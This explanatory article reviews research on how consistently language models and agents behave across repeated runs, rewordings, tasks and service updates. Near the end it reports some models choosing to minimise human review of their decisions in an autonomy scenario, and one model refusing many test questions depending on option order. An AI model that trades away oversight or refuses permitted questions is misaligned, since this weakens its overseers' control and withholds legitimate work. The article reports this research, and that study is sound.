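*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws, but only changes to the serving software control the rounding. The most thorough change is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's completions were identical.

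Deterministic inference is slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the lab's first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% more than the standard time. The lab attributes much of the difference to unoptimised code, so these figures may not hold for later versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on these kernels to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used serving program.

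Less demanding remedies are also less effective. Storing numbers with more digits reduces rounding errors but takes more memory, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that it can't guarantee consistency, because no finite format represents every number exactly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) instead examines training the model further to make near-ties between the top two tokens rarer.

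Thinking Machines Lab warns that even with batch-invariant kernels, a different chip or software version may change the result. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the type and number of chips affected reasoning models' answers at temperature 0. A provider that spreads its traffic over several kinds of chip could therefore still return different answers to the same prompt.

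API users can't install kernels on the provider's servers, so they have to treat each call as a new measurement. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, did this when testing 42 model deployments on particle physics software. When one provider rejected four calls, they repeated the calls with the same settings but recorded the answers as new measurements, because that provider's output varied at temperature 0. Exact repetition is most useful for reproducing a particular failure. A tester who wants to know how often customers with the same story get different answers should leave the variation in and measure it.

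### Success at least once, and success every time

Developers who test agents usually count successes, and they summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* runs, and pass^k is the probability of success in all *k*. For one task with success probability *p* and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.9 and eight runs, pass@8 is almost exactly 1, while pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 0.43. A high pass@8 helps a programmer who can generate eight patches and keep one that passes the tests. The shop needs a high pass^8 because a correct answer to one customer doesn't help the others.

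Published results often show a wide gap between the two. *Skill Roulette* (2026) summarises results from CAR-bench's hardest category of tasks, where frontier agents succeeded in all three trials less than half the time, though they more often succeeded in at least one. Neither measure captures consistency exactly, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent but has a pass^k of 0. Both also require an answer key, so they can't score the day-34 refund, and the agreement rate is the better choice for that case.

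Over a whole benchmark, the two figures also depend on how much the tasks differ. In *XRepoSkill*, for example, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent, four times on each of the 113 long programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. They repeated this with each of two sets of advice that other programs had distilled from past attempts, one made by their own method, also called XRepoSkill, and one by an earlier method, Trace2Skill. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

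| Agent | Mean success | At least once in four | All four | Some runs but not all | All four, if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 45.6% | 77.9% | 17.7% | 60% | 4.3% |
| With Trace2Skill | 49.3% | 81.4% | 21.2% | 60% | 5.9% |
| With XRepoSkill | 58.6% | 89.4% | 32.7% | 57% | 11.8% |

If mini-SWE-agent had the same 45.6% chance of solving every task, it would solve 4.3% of them in all four runs and 91% at least once. It actually solved 17.7% every time and 77.9% at least once, so more tasks than expected always succeeded and more always failed. The agent's reliability clearly varies by task. Some tasks also succeed in only some runs, because if each task always succeeded or always failed, both figures would equal the mean. Raising a benchmark's average score to the power *k* therefore usually underestimates pass^k, and a tester has to repeat each task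 to measure it.

The XRepoSkill advice raised the mean by 13 percentage points but reduced the share of tasks with mixed results only from 60% to 57%, so an agent can improve on average and still be unpredictable on nearly as many tasks.

Estimates of pass^k also need many more than *k* runs. The usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With ten runs and *k* = 9, a task with ten successes counts as 1, a task with nine counts as 0.1, and a task with eight or fewer counts as 0. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares two ways of giving tools to a coding agent. With ten runs per task, the better arrangement's advantage for one model grew from 0.059 at pass^5 to 0.074 at pass^9. With 30 runs, it shrank from 0.067 to 0.060. The same arrangement led both times, but ten runs were too few to establish how its advantage changed with *k*.

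### A steady average over changing decisions

A benchmark average can hide changes in individual results. Of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 20 in all four runs and 25 in none. The other 68 had mixed results, averaging just under two successes in four runs. These counts imply that two runs differ, on average, on between 30% and 39% of all tasks. Guo and colleagues still report a 95% confidence interval of only ±2.5 percentage points for the mean success rate. The interval is narrow because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others.

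More tasks make the average steadier without making any single result more repeatable. With this much change per task, a score would typically move by about 4 percentage points from run to run if it were based on 113 tasks, and by less than 1 if it were based on 2,910.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *ComponentBench* for agents that operate web pages. They repeated 278 of the benchmark's 2,910 short tasks, such as setting a slider or filtering a table. Success rates moved by at most 1.4 percentage points and the ranking stayed the same, but results on borderline tasks changed. On 278 tasks, 1.4 points is a net change of four tasks. Four might have switched from failure to success with no others changing, or 24 might have switched one way and 20 the other.

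On a small benchmark, even the average score varies between runs. Singh and Vempati ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, five times on their own computer, and it passed between 13 and 16 of the 28 tasks. A single run of the same model through a hosted service passed 16, compared with 14 in the main local run. Both scores fall within the range of the five local runs, so the difference is not good evidence that the model performs better on the hosted service.

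### Same result, different route

An agent can also reach the same result by different steps. Besides outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues therefore compare the mix of action types and the order of actions in each pair of runs, and measure how much resources such as time and cost vary.

To compare the order of actions, they count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the purchase, reads the policy and issues the refund in one run, but reads the policy first in the next. Both runs contain the same actions, so the mix of actions scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in a sequence of three, so the order scores 0.33, although the customer would notice no difference.

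The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, and the study used only the 26 airline tasks in which an earlier audit had found no errors. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and newer models were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Across runs, the mix of actions was much more stable than their order. Time and computing costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.

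Rounding isn't the only source of inconsistency in these results. The reasoning models ran at their default settings, so they still sampled randomly, and GAIA's web pages can change between runs. The results are still relevant to anyone who has to use the agents as they are, but they don't show how much of the inconsistency better serving software would remove.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their behaviour varies more. For outcome consistency, the explanation may be simpler. Their formula gives the maximum score to a task that a model fails every time, and weaker models have more such tasks.

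The study found that consistency tended to rise or fall steadily with task difficulty. One might instead expect it to be lowest at the middle level, with easy tasks always succeeding and hard ones always failing. The finding fits this expectation if the benchmark covers only half of the difficulty range. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones would become steadily less consistent as tasks get harder, and one that goes from 50% to 10% would become steadily more consistent.

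Yagubyan's experiment kept the environment constant by using ten simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models from 2024 and 2025 did 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times each at a temperature of 1. Yagubyan scored the order of tool calls by the same method as Rabanser and colleagues, and scored arguments (the details passed to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase) by the share that two runs had in common.

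Tool sequences scored 0.87 on average and arguments scored 0.69. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. If two runs call different tools at the same step, their arguments count as having nothing in common, and a reworded email counts as a different argument. Argument consistency was lower for vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" (0.52) than for the other tasks (0.72). The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

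The order of tool calls was fairly stable here but unstable in the larger study, probably because Yagubyan's runs were short. Easy tasks took about two tool calls and hard ones three, which leaves little to rearrange. The short runs also weaken one of the paper's practical suggestions. Yagubyan recommends monitoring only the first two steps because 60% of first differences appeared there, but most runs had few later steps in which to differ.

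Yagubyan also found that groups of runs with stable tool sequences were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for groups with less stable sequences, whereas argument consistency had no clear relation to correctness. The scoring creates part of the link with tool sequences, because a run that skipped a required tool failed the correctness check and also lowered the sequence score. Whether varying arguments do harm depends on the task. In the shop, the refund amount is an argument, so an agent that always looks up the order and then issues a refund would score 1 for its tool sequence even if it paid back £80 in one session and £40 in the next. In the τ-bench tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

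Pass-or-fail scoring can also be too coarse. Singh and Vempati sent one request to a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, 100 times. All 100 answers failed, so the model was perfectly consistent by outcome. But while every answer broke the software's format, only 46 or 58 also got the physics wrong, depending on how strictly the researchers counted omissions.

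## Consistency across rewordings and task types

Fresh-start consistency is measured with identical prompts, but customers with the same story rarely send the same message. One customer asking for a refund writes that she has been in hospital, and another writes that an operation kept her away from the post office. A third asks the shop to waive a late fee instead. A shop that has measured fresh-start consistency still doesn't know how its model will treat these three customers.

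### Where a rewording becomes a different task

A tester can change the refund request in ways that range from trivial to drastic.

| Change | In the shop | Reason to answer differently? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | "I've been in hospital" becomes "I was laid up on a ward" | None |
| New answer format | The model fills in a form field instead of writing a sentence | None |
| New decision structure | The shoes cost £2,000 instead of £40, or the model advises a clerk who decides | Possibly |
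| New domain | A warranty claim for a kettle | Probably |
| New kind of task | A questionnaire about the model's own leniency | Yes, since there is no customer to decide about |

A variant is still a parallel form if the change gives no one a reason to answer differently, whatever their attitude to refunds. New wordings and formats meet this condition, but a new price doesn't, because a careful clerk might want proof of a hospital stay before refunding £2,000 shoes and not £40 ones. Changing the price alters only a few characters, so a short edit doesn't guarantee a parallel form.

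*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) formalises a similar condition. Its tests of AI agents assume that a variant has the same distribution of correct outputs as the original. (The day-34 refund has no correct output, so the tester has to ask about reasons instead.) The paper compares two groups of variants. Prompt-level changes paraphrase the instructions, translate them into another language and back, or add irrelevant text. Task-level changes alter the agent's surroundings, for example by renaming variables throughout a program or reordering the columns of a database. The paper reports that agents that coped with prompt-level changes were systematically brittle under task-level changes.

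Some of the task-level changes also demand more of the agent. In one, the agent had to fetch the problem description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. An agent that fails this version may lack the skill to use the tracker rather than be inconsistent. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It gives each of 169 smartphone tasks a short instruction and a detailed one with the same goal, but the two are not parallel forms, because the detailed instruction lists the steps and the agent no longer has to plan.

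### What a new wording costs

Suppose the model approves the original request with probability *p*₁ and a reworded one with probability *p*₂. Two sessions with different wordings then agree with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Agreement between sessions with different wordings is lower than the average agreement between sessions with the same wording, and the difference is (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². With approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, same-wording agreement averages 0.67 and different-wording agreement is 0.58, a difference of 0.09. A tester who had only the 0.58 might blame the wording for all the disagreement, although most of it comes from sampling. If she looked only at the 0.09, she might underestimate the effect of the wording, because 30 fewer customers in every 100 get a refund with the second wording. She needs to run each wording repeatedly and compare the two approval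 rates.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. They rephrased every item, reversed the order of the answer options, or replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. Then they counted how many answers stayed exactly the same.

| Model and questionnaire | Rephrased items | Reversed options | Changed punctuation |
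|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, sexism | 0.41 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sexism | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, racism | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Llama 3.3 70B kept every answer when the punctuation changed but fewer than half when the items changed, so the wording clearly mattered. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers when the options appeared in reverse, close to the 17% expected from picking among six options at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answers about as often after a punctuation change as after a full rephrasing, which suggests that much of the change came from ordinary sampling variation. The consistency figures can't confirm this because they aren't corrected for disagreement between repeated runs of the same wording.

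People aren't perfectly consistent across rephrasings either. Jung and colleagues gave both versions to 144 people and found that most models fell within the human range. The comparison is lenient because a model counted as outside the range only if its consistency would have made it an outlier among people.

### One gamble in many wordings

The gambling experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, with its even chance of 20 tokens of play money or nothing, applies parallel forms to four current models. Each of the eleven sure payments, from 5 to 15 tokens, appears 50 times. The researchers fit a curve to the share of sure choices at each payment *s*:

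P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*s*)))

The certainty equivalent is the payment at which the curve crosses 50%, or −*b*₀/*b*₁. The paper then estimates it again after changing the order of the two options, the answer format, the presentation (all eleven payments in one context or each in its own) and the text. Structural variants rewrite the prompt, for example in legal language or as a game show. Semantic variants add a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday." The paper counts 37 structural and 31 semantic variants, but its appendix lists only 31 structural variants, including the original.

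| Model | Repeats (standard deviation) | Presentation | Option order | Answer format | Structural | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 1.459 | 0.950 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

All figures are in tokens, and a lower figure means a more stable model. The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable model in one place, but this is evidently a mistake, since elsewhere it describes Opus 5 as the exception to a trend towards consistency.

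The first column estimates the spread of a single round of choices, while the others give the largest difference between estimates that are each based on 50 rounds, so they are not directly comparable. Averaging over 50 rounds cuts a spread of 0.312 to about 0.04, and two such averages would typically differ by about 0.06 by chance. The shift of 1.459 is more than 20 times that, and repeating the original prompt any number of times would not have revealed it.

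The structural and semantic columns leave out the most extreme fifth of the estimates, so the worst wordings may have moved Opus 5 by more than 0.9 tokens. However, some of these variants aren't parallel forms, because they give the model a reason to choose differently. One semantic variant states that the tokens convert to computing credits, and a few structural variants add that the model's goal is to maximise tokens. Swapping the order of the two options gives the model no such reason, yet it produced a shift of 0.95 tokens.

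### A disposition or a calculation

The near-zero figures for the other three models could come from calculating expected value, so they don't establish a steady attitude to risk. The gamble's expected value, its average payout over many plays, is 10 tokens. A model that works this out and takes the larger amount will choose the gamble over any sure payment below 10 and refuse it for any above 10. This rule determines ten of the eleven choices, all except the tie at 10. If the model takes the sure payment at the tie, its choices switch between 9 and 10, and the fitted certainty equivalent is about 9.5. The full-size GPT-5.6 scored 9.49.

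Small shifts in preference can also go undetected because of the steps between payments. In a related experiment by the same researchers, models that switched between 9 and 10 had a 95% interval from 9.02 to 9.98. A preference could move by almost a token without changing any choice, so a zero in the table means only that the switch stayed between the same two payments.

Mikaelson and colleagues themselves suspect that the models are calculating their answers. Among 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the spread generally fell from one generation to the next, while the full-size models' certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 (GPT-4.1) to 9.49. Older models came closer to 10 when they saw all the payments together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

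Models can also be stable without calculating expected value. The researchers also wrote realistic scenarios in which models tended to avoid risk. In some, a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a regulator seizing a bank. Rewording these scenarios moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the range of outcomes, even though the models' choices were far from the expected value. In others, the low outcome only meant less of something, such as revenue, and rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24%. The tentative explanation is that models are stable when a scenario points to a single rule, such as "take the higher average" or "never let the bridge close".

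A model that always calculates has a disposition, since it reliably treats such a choice as an arithmetic problem. But the gamble can't show whether the model would also calculate when more is at stake or when the numbers are part of a story, so the tester has to change the task to find out.

### Larger stakes and other beneficiaries

In the dollar version of the experiment, the expected value rose in steps from $10 to $10 million, with payouts always 50% above or below it. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10. At $10 million, it would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid the risk, accepting roughly $9.2 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The share that Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up rose from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 10% to 24%. The prompt stated the expected value, so these models weren't failing to calculate it. Two of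 the four models in the table above were therefore nearly perfectly stable on the token gamble but still changed their attitude to risk with the size of the bet.

The researchers next varied who would receive the tokens. Nine models chose for themselves, for a person or for another AI.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
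| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

The five models that reliably distinguished between recipients (Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick) were all most cautious on behalf of a person. Telling the models that the tokens would bring extra processors, money or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour also made most of them more cautious. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure payment. GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any of these consequences. (Extra processors count here as a new decision, although computing credits counted as a mere rewording in the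 stability test.)

### Same level, same ranking

The table on beneficiaries shows whether each model stays at the same level across tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol does at 9.50. It also shows whether the models keep the same order, so that the most cautious model in one task is also the most cautious in the next.

The order of the models changes considerably. Kimi K3 is among the least cautious when it plays for itself and the most cautious when it plays for a person. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This figure is rough because five models tie at 9.50 when playing for themselves. But a shop that wanted the most careful model for its customers could not have picked it from tests in which the models played for themselves.

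A model's rank can stay the same when the instructions change but still depend on what the tester scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of 11 models on Zhang and colleagues' smartphone tasks, with both short and detailed instructions. But it had the lowest score for recovery, which measures how reliably and quickly an agent gets back on course after a wrong step.

### A similarity score for coding agents

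So far the evidence has come from choices between two options. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, look for cross-task consistency in long sequences of actions. Their Behavioral Consistency Metric (BCM) takes four steps:

1. Describe each run by 12 features, such as its number of steps, the share of steps with errors and the share spent editing files.
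2. Train a classifier to predict from these features whether the run solved its task.
3. Split each prediction into the amounts that the 12 features added or subtracted. These amounts form a vector *φ*.
4. Average the cosine similarity of the vectors over all pairs of runs by the same system:

BCM = average over *i* < *j* of (*φᵢ* · *φⱼ*) / (|*φᵢ*| |*φⱼ*|)

The similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so two runs count as similar when the same features raise or lower their predicted chances. The global score uses all of a system's runs. The within-task score compares only repeated attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks with at least three attempts. The data consist of 9,191 runs on software problems.

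| System | Across tasks | Within tasks | Tasks with three or more attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 | 60 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 | 60 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.814 | 0.897 | 4 | 25% |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 | 100 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 | 132 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 | 261 | 15% |

Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the two kinds of consistency are separate and can move in opposite directions. The Llama agents behaved fairly similarly when they repeated a task, but their behaviour on different tasks had little in common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour appears to have varied more between attempts at the same task than between attempts at different tasks.

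The agent's behaviour alone can't explain that reversal. Let *m*ₜ be the average of the vectors for task *t*, after scaling each to length 1. The expected similarity is |*m*ₜ|² between two independent attempts at task *t*, and *m*ₛ · *m*ₜ between attempts at tasks *s* and *t*. Since *m*ₛ · *m*ₜ is never more than the average of |*m*ₛ|² and |*m*ₜ|², if every task in a set has equal weight, similarity across the set can't exceed similarity within its tasks. (The loss of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² from rewording a refund request follows from the same inequality.) The reversal for Claude 3.7 Sonnet must therefore arise because the two scores cover different tasks or weight them differently. The global score uses all 2,938 runs, while the within-task score uses only 60 tasks that happened to have several attempts.

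The inequality requires the gap for the Llama agents to lie in this direction, so only its size is informative, and the size depends on the method. When the researchers compared the 12 features directly, after scaling them to a common spread, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54 across tasks, and the gap between Llama and the others disappeared.

One possible cause is that the score depends on where a system lies relative to the average of all systems. Suppose the classifier used only the number of steps and favoured short runs, and the average run took 50 steps. An agent that always took 15 to 25 steps would get a positive contribution every time and a similarity of 1. An agent that varied just as much but took 45 to 55 steps would get positive and negative contributions about equally often, so its similarity would be close to 0.

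The classifier is also weak. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random successful run above a random failed one, is 0.690; guessing would give 0.5. Banerjee and Raichura did not test whether another classifier or set of features would change the results. They acknowledge that the features describe the form of a run and don't show whether the agent understood the bug. All three Llama systems ran in one scaffold, SWE-agent, so the comparison with the proprietary systems may partly reflect the software around the models. Every model in the study dates from 2024 or early 2025. The study demonstrates a way to compare behaviour between tasks, but the metric's values are not yet good evidence of how consistent any current agent is.

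### Questionnaires and actions

Asking a model about itself is the easiest test to run, but it is also the least like the refund decision. Jung and colleagues compared their 17 models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in ordinary tasks, leaving out one model that couldn't follow the task instructions. To measure sexism, they had the models write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women and counted the stereotyped words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who differed only in stated race. For moral values, they asked the models for advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague.

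Scores on different questionnaires correlated roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But better scores did not predict better behaviour. The correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative for morality, and weakly to strongly negative for sexism and racism, where models with better scores often behaved worse. Agreement between two questionnaires may therefore reflect little more than a shared way of answering questionnaires. The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

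The negative correlations have other possible explanations. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in neighbourhood quality between white and Black users grew with model size, from 0.86 in the smallest model to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21 in the larger ones. Larger models may have learned more about which neighbourhoods are wealthy and who lives there. A small model that picks from the list almost at random would look unbiased.

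The letters are a weaker measure still. The models' average scores ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, and repeated runs of a single model typically varied by nearly 0.1, so the models' order is uncertain. The published list of stereotypically female words also includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so grammar alone raises the scores of letters about women. The 16 models come from a handful of families, so they provide less information than 16 unrelated models would. The study does establish that a good questionnaire score does not guarantee good behaviour. Similarly, models playing ADHD personas gave stable self-reports even though their conversation changed.

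### The same argument about people

Psychologists argued decades earlier about how consistently people behave. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the research and found that measures of the same trait in different situations rarely correlated above about 0.3. Someone who was honest in one setting was only slightly more likely than others to be honest in another. Mischel concluded that broad traits predict particular actions poorly.

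Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single action is a poor measure of anything. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages were far more stable than behaviour on any one day. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at *r*, then averages over two separate sets of *k* situations correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3 and ten situations in each set, the result is 0.81. Yet the average of ten situations still correlates at only 0.49 with behaviour in one new situation. A benchmark with ten kinds of customer request could thus rank models reliably by average leniency but predict only moderately well which of them is more lenient about warranties. In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake also objected that averaging over repeated occasions mainly shows stability over time rather than consistency between situations.

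In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that the variation could be part of a personality. Two children may be equally aggressive on average, but one is aggressive when other children tease him and the other when adults tell him off. If each pattern recurs, it describes the child better than the average does. Mischel and Shoda called such patterns "if … then" profiles.

Opus 5 could have such a profile, since in the token experiments it is most cautious for a person, less so for itself and least for another AI. To establish that, a tester would have to repeat the three conditions in several wordings and check that the ranking stays the same.

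### When varying is the right response

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested models on 13 realistic scenarios, six from human life and seven about the AI itself. They first measured how each model responded to bets presented as bare numbers, to separate the effect of the scenario from that of the bet's size and spread. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from this baseline in only one scenario, the choice of a fund for teachers' pensions. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine scenarios.

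In one scenario, the model could make a fixed number of decisions in every 100 without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14, although the gamble averages 45. It explained that independence was not something to maximise and that oversight catches its mistakes. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol computed the average of 45 and took the gamble over a fixed 34. By the standard of cross-task consistency, Opus 5 did worse. Someone who wants an AI system to treat its own autonomy differently from play money would prefer its answer. (A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, as the researchers point out.)

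Newer models seem to be more consistent partly because they ignore the scenario. In nearly all the model families compared, older models also calculated the expected value in most of the cases where they chose against it, but the scenario led them to choose against it more often than newer models did. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. People's attitudes to risk differ between money and health, so a model that treats both alike may suit its users less well than one that treats them differently.

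But any inconsistency can be excused as a response to context unless the tester decides in advance which differences between tasks should matter. The shop could write down that opened medicine calls for stricter decisions than unworn shoes, then check that the difference appears in every wording of both requests. Variation that depends on irrelevant details fails this check. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 declined the autonomy scenario 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the fixed number did. The researchers left this model out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions.

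## Stability over time and across service updates

A shop that tests its model in January wants to rely on the results in June. Even if the customers' messages, the settings and the interface stay the same, the model may treat the hospital customer differently by then. Three kinds of change could cause this.

| What changed | In the shop | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The model's name now refers to a newer snapshot | Call a pinned snapshot |
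| The service around them | The provider edits the system prompt, reroutes requests, compresses the weights to save memory, or introduces a fault | Run the model on one's own computers |
| The outside world | The prompt gives a new date, or a search returns a new page on consumer rights | Replay the old date and the old search results |

The shop sees only the combined effect of changes to the weights, the service and the outside world. It can identify changes in the outside world by saving every full request, including the date and any search or database results. If January's saved requests get the same decisions in June but new requests don't, the outside world has changed and the model probably hasn't. Distinguishing changes to the weights from changes to the service is harder because the provider controls both.

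### Names that stay put and names that move

A pinned snapshot fixes only the weights. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model ID stays the same, and that these changes occasionally have small effects on behaviour. If a developer sees behaviour change unexpectedly under the same ID, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

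Other names are designed to switch to newer snapshots. In 2025, Anthropic typically redirected its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of the name "chat-latest" on 28 May 2026 and new snapshots for it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A shop that used this name from July to mid-October would have had three different models. The rule for choosing the snapshot also changed. In June the name referred to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by October it referred to the latest model for paying subscribers. OpenAI recommends other names for production use.

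Pinned snapshots also expire. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and customers get at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose snapshot dates from 29 September 2025, on 30 September 2026 and retired it two months later. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them. A customer that wants to run the old model beside its replacement may have only two months to do it.

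A provider can remove a setting while keeping the model available. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier versions already rejected non-default values for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature either. A shop that ran its January test at temperature 0 can't repeat it on these models.

### Before and after a documented update

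If the provider announces an update and keeps the old snapshot available, the shop can run both versions on the same day, alternating between them. The outside world is then the same for both versions and the service is nearly the same, so a difference in approval rates most likely comes from the weights. If the old snapshot is gone, the shop can only compare the new version with its saved results, and the outside world or the service may also have changed since it collected them.

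The best-known comparison of two versions dates from July 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from about 98% to about 2%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. The results led to a public dispute, and many readers took them as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

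Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%. In their view, GPT-4 had mostly switched from one default answer to the other. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as delivered, but the study hadn't checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

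When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, but by much less than before, from 84% in March to 51% in June, which is about the level of guessing. They attributed part of this drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to. If they are right, that part reflects a change in behaviour that another prompt might reverse.

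Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction matters to anyone who wants to know what a model can do, but the shop depends on how the model behaves. If new formatting marks prevent the shop's software from reading a reply, the customer doesn't get her refund, however capable the model is.

### A version gap that did not hold

A before-and-after comparison also requires an estimate of how much each version varies without an update. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows why. Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable problem and one made impossible by a single changed value or assumption, such as a load beyond the point at which a beam collapses. Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the researchers counted how many impossible problems each model rejected.

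Yang and Wang found that newer versions of two Claude models did far better than older ones. About a day later, they ran all four versions again in fresh calls.

| Model | First run | Repeats | Fresh run a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23 of 30 | 26, 29 | 12 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 of 30 | None | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 of 30 | 29, 28 | 27 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 30 | None | 0 of 16 |

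The Sonnet gap held, although a usage quota cut the older model's run short and left only ten pairs for the planned test. The Opus gap did not hold in the main test, which used 21 pairs. In the first collection, Opus 5 rejected 15 impossible problems that Opus 4.8 missed, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 missed (p = 0.0026 after correction for multiple tests). In the second collection, the counts were 2 and 0, far too small to establish a difference.

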